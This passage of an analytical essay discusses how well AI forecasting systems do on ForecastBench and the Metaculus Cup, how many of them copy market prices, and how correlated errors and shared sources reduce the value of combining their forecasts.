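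In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) tested the objection on more than 420,000 forecasts. Of 527 entries on ForecastBench, 442 were significantly less accurate than the market, and none was demonstrably more accurate after a correction for the number of tests. This comparison slightly disadvantages the forecasters, because it uses the market price on the day the forecasts were due, and they had seen the price from ten days earlier. Even against the older price, 204 of the 273 entries on the leaderboard did no better than if they had copied it. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest to beating the market. The superforecasters, like the AI systems, had seen the earlier prices.

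Humans seem to be slightly ahead on a test where AI systems have no market prices to copy. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026), also by Alexander, reports that people took the first two places in the spring round of the Metaculus Cup, a contest of about fifty questions, and a system from the company Preseen came third. The same system was about 40th partway through the summer round, so a single ranking means little. Alexander estimated that the best systems still trailed Metaculus's professional forecasters and would catch up in about six months.

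For a combined forecast, the models' accuracy matters less than whether they make the same mistakes. ForecastBench's rankings don't include correlations between the systems' errors, but some systems' copying of market prices suggests that they share errors. Dominus found that 77 of 531 sets of forecasts correlated with the market price at more than 0.95. If two systems both stay close to a price of 70% and the event doesn't happen, both will miss by about 70 points. If errors correlated at 0.9, ten systems would provide about as much information as 1.1 independent ones. Withholding the price doesn't produce ten useful independent forecasts either. ForecastBench's own baseline models scored 68.1 on market questions with the price and 51.5 without it, on a scale where always answering 50% earns 50.

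Forecasting systems without a common price may still use the same sources. When Alexander asked two of them whether the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040, they gave 7% and 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5% to 10%. The three may agree because the evidence is clear, or because they found the same articles. Overlap would be hard to avoid in forecasts of the date of HLMI, because a system that searches the web will find the AI Impacts surveys, the expert panel and the Metaculus medians. An analyst who added its answer to theirs would partly count the same forecasts twice.
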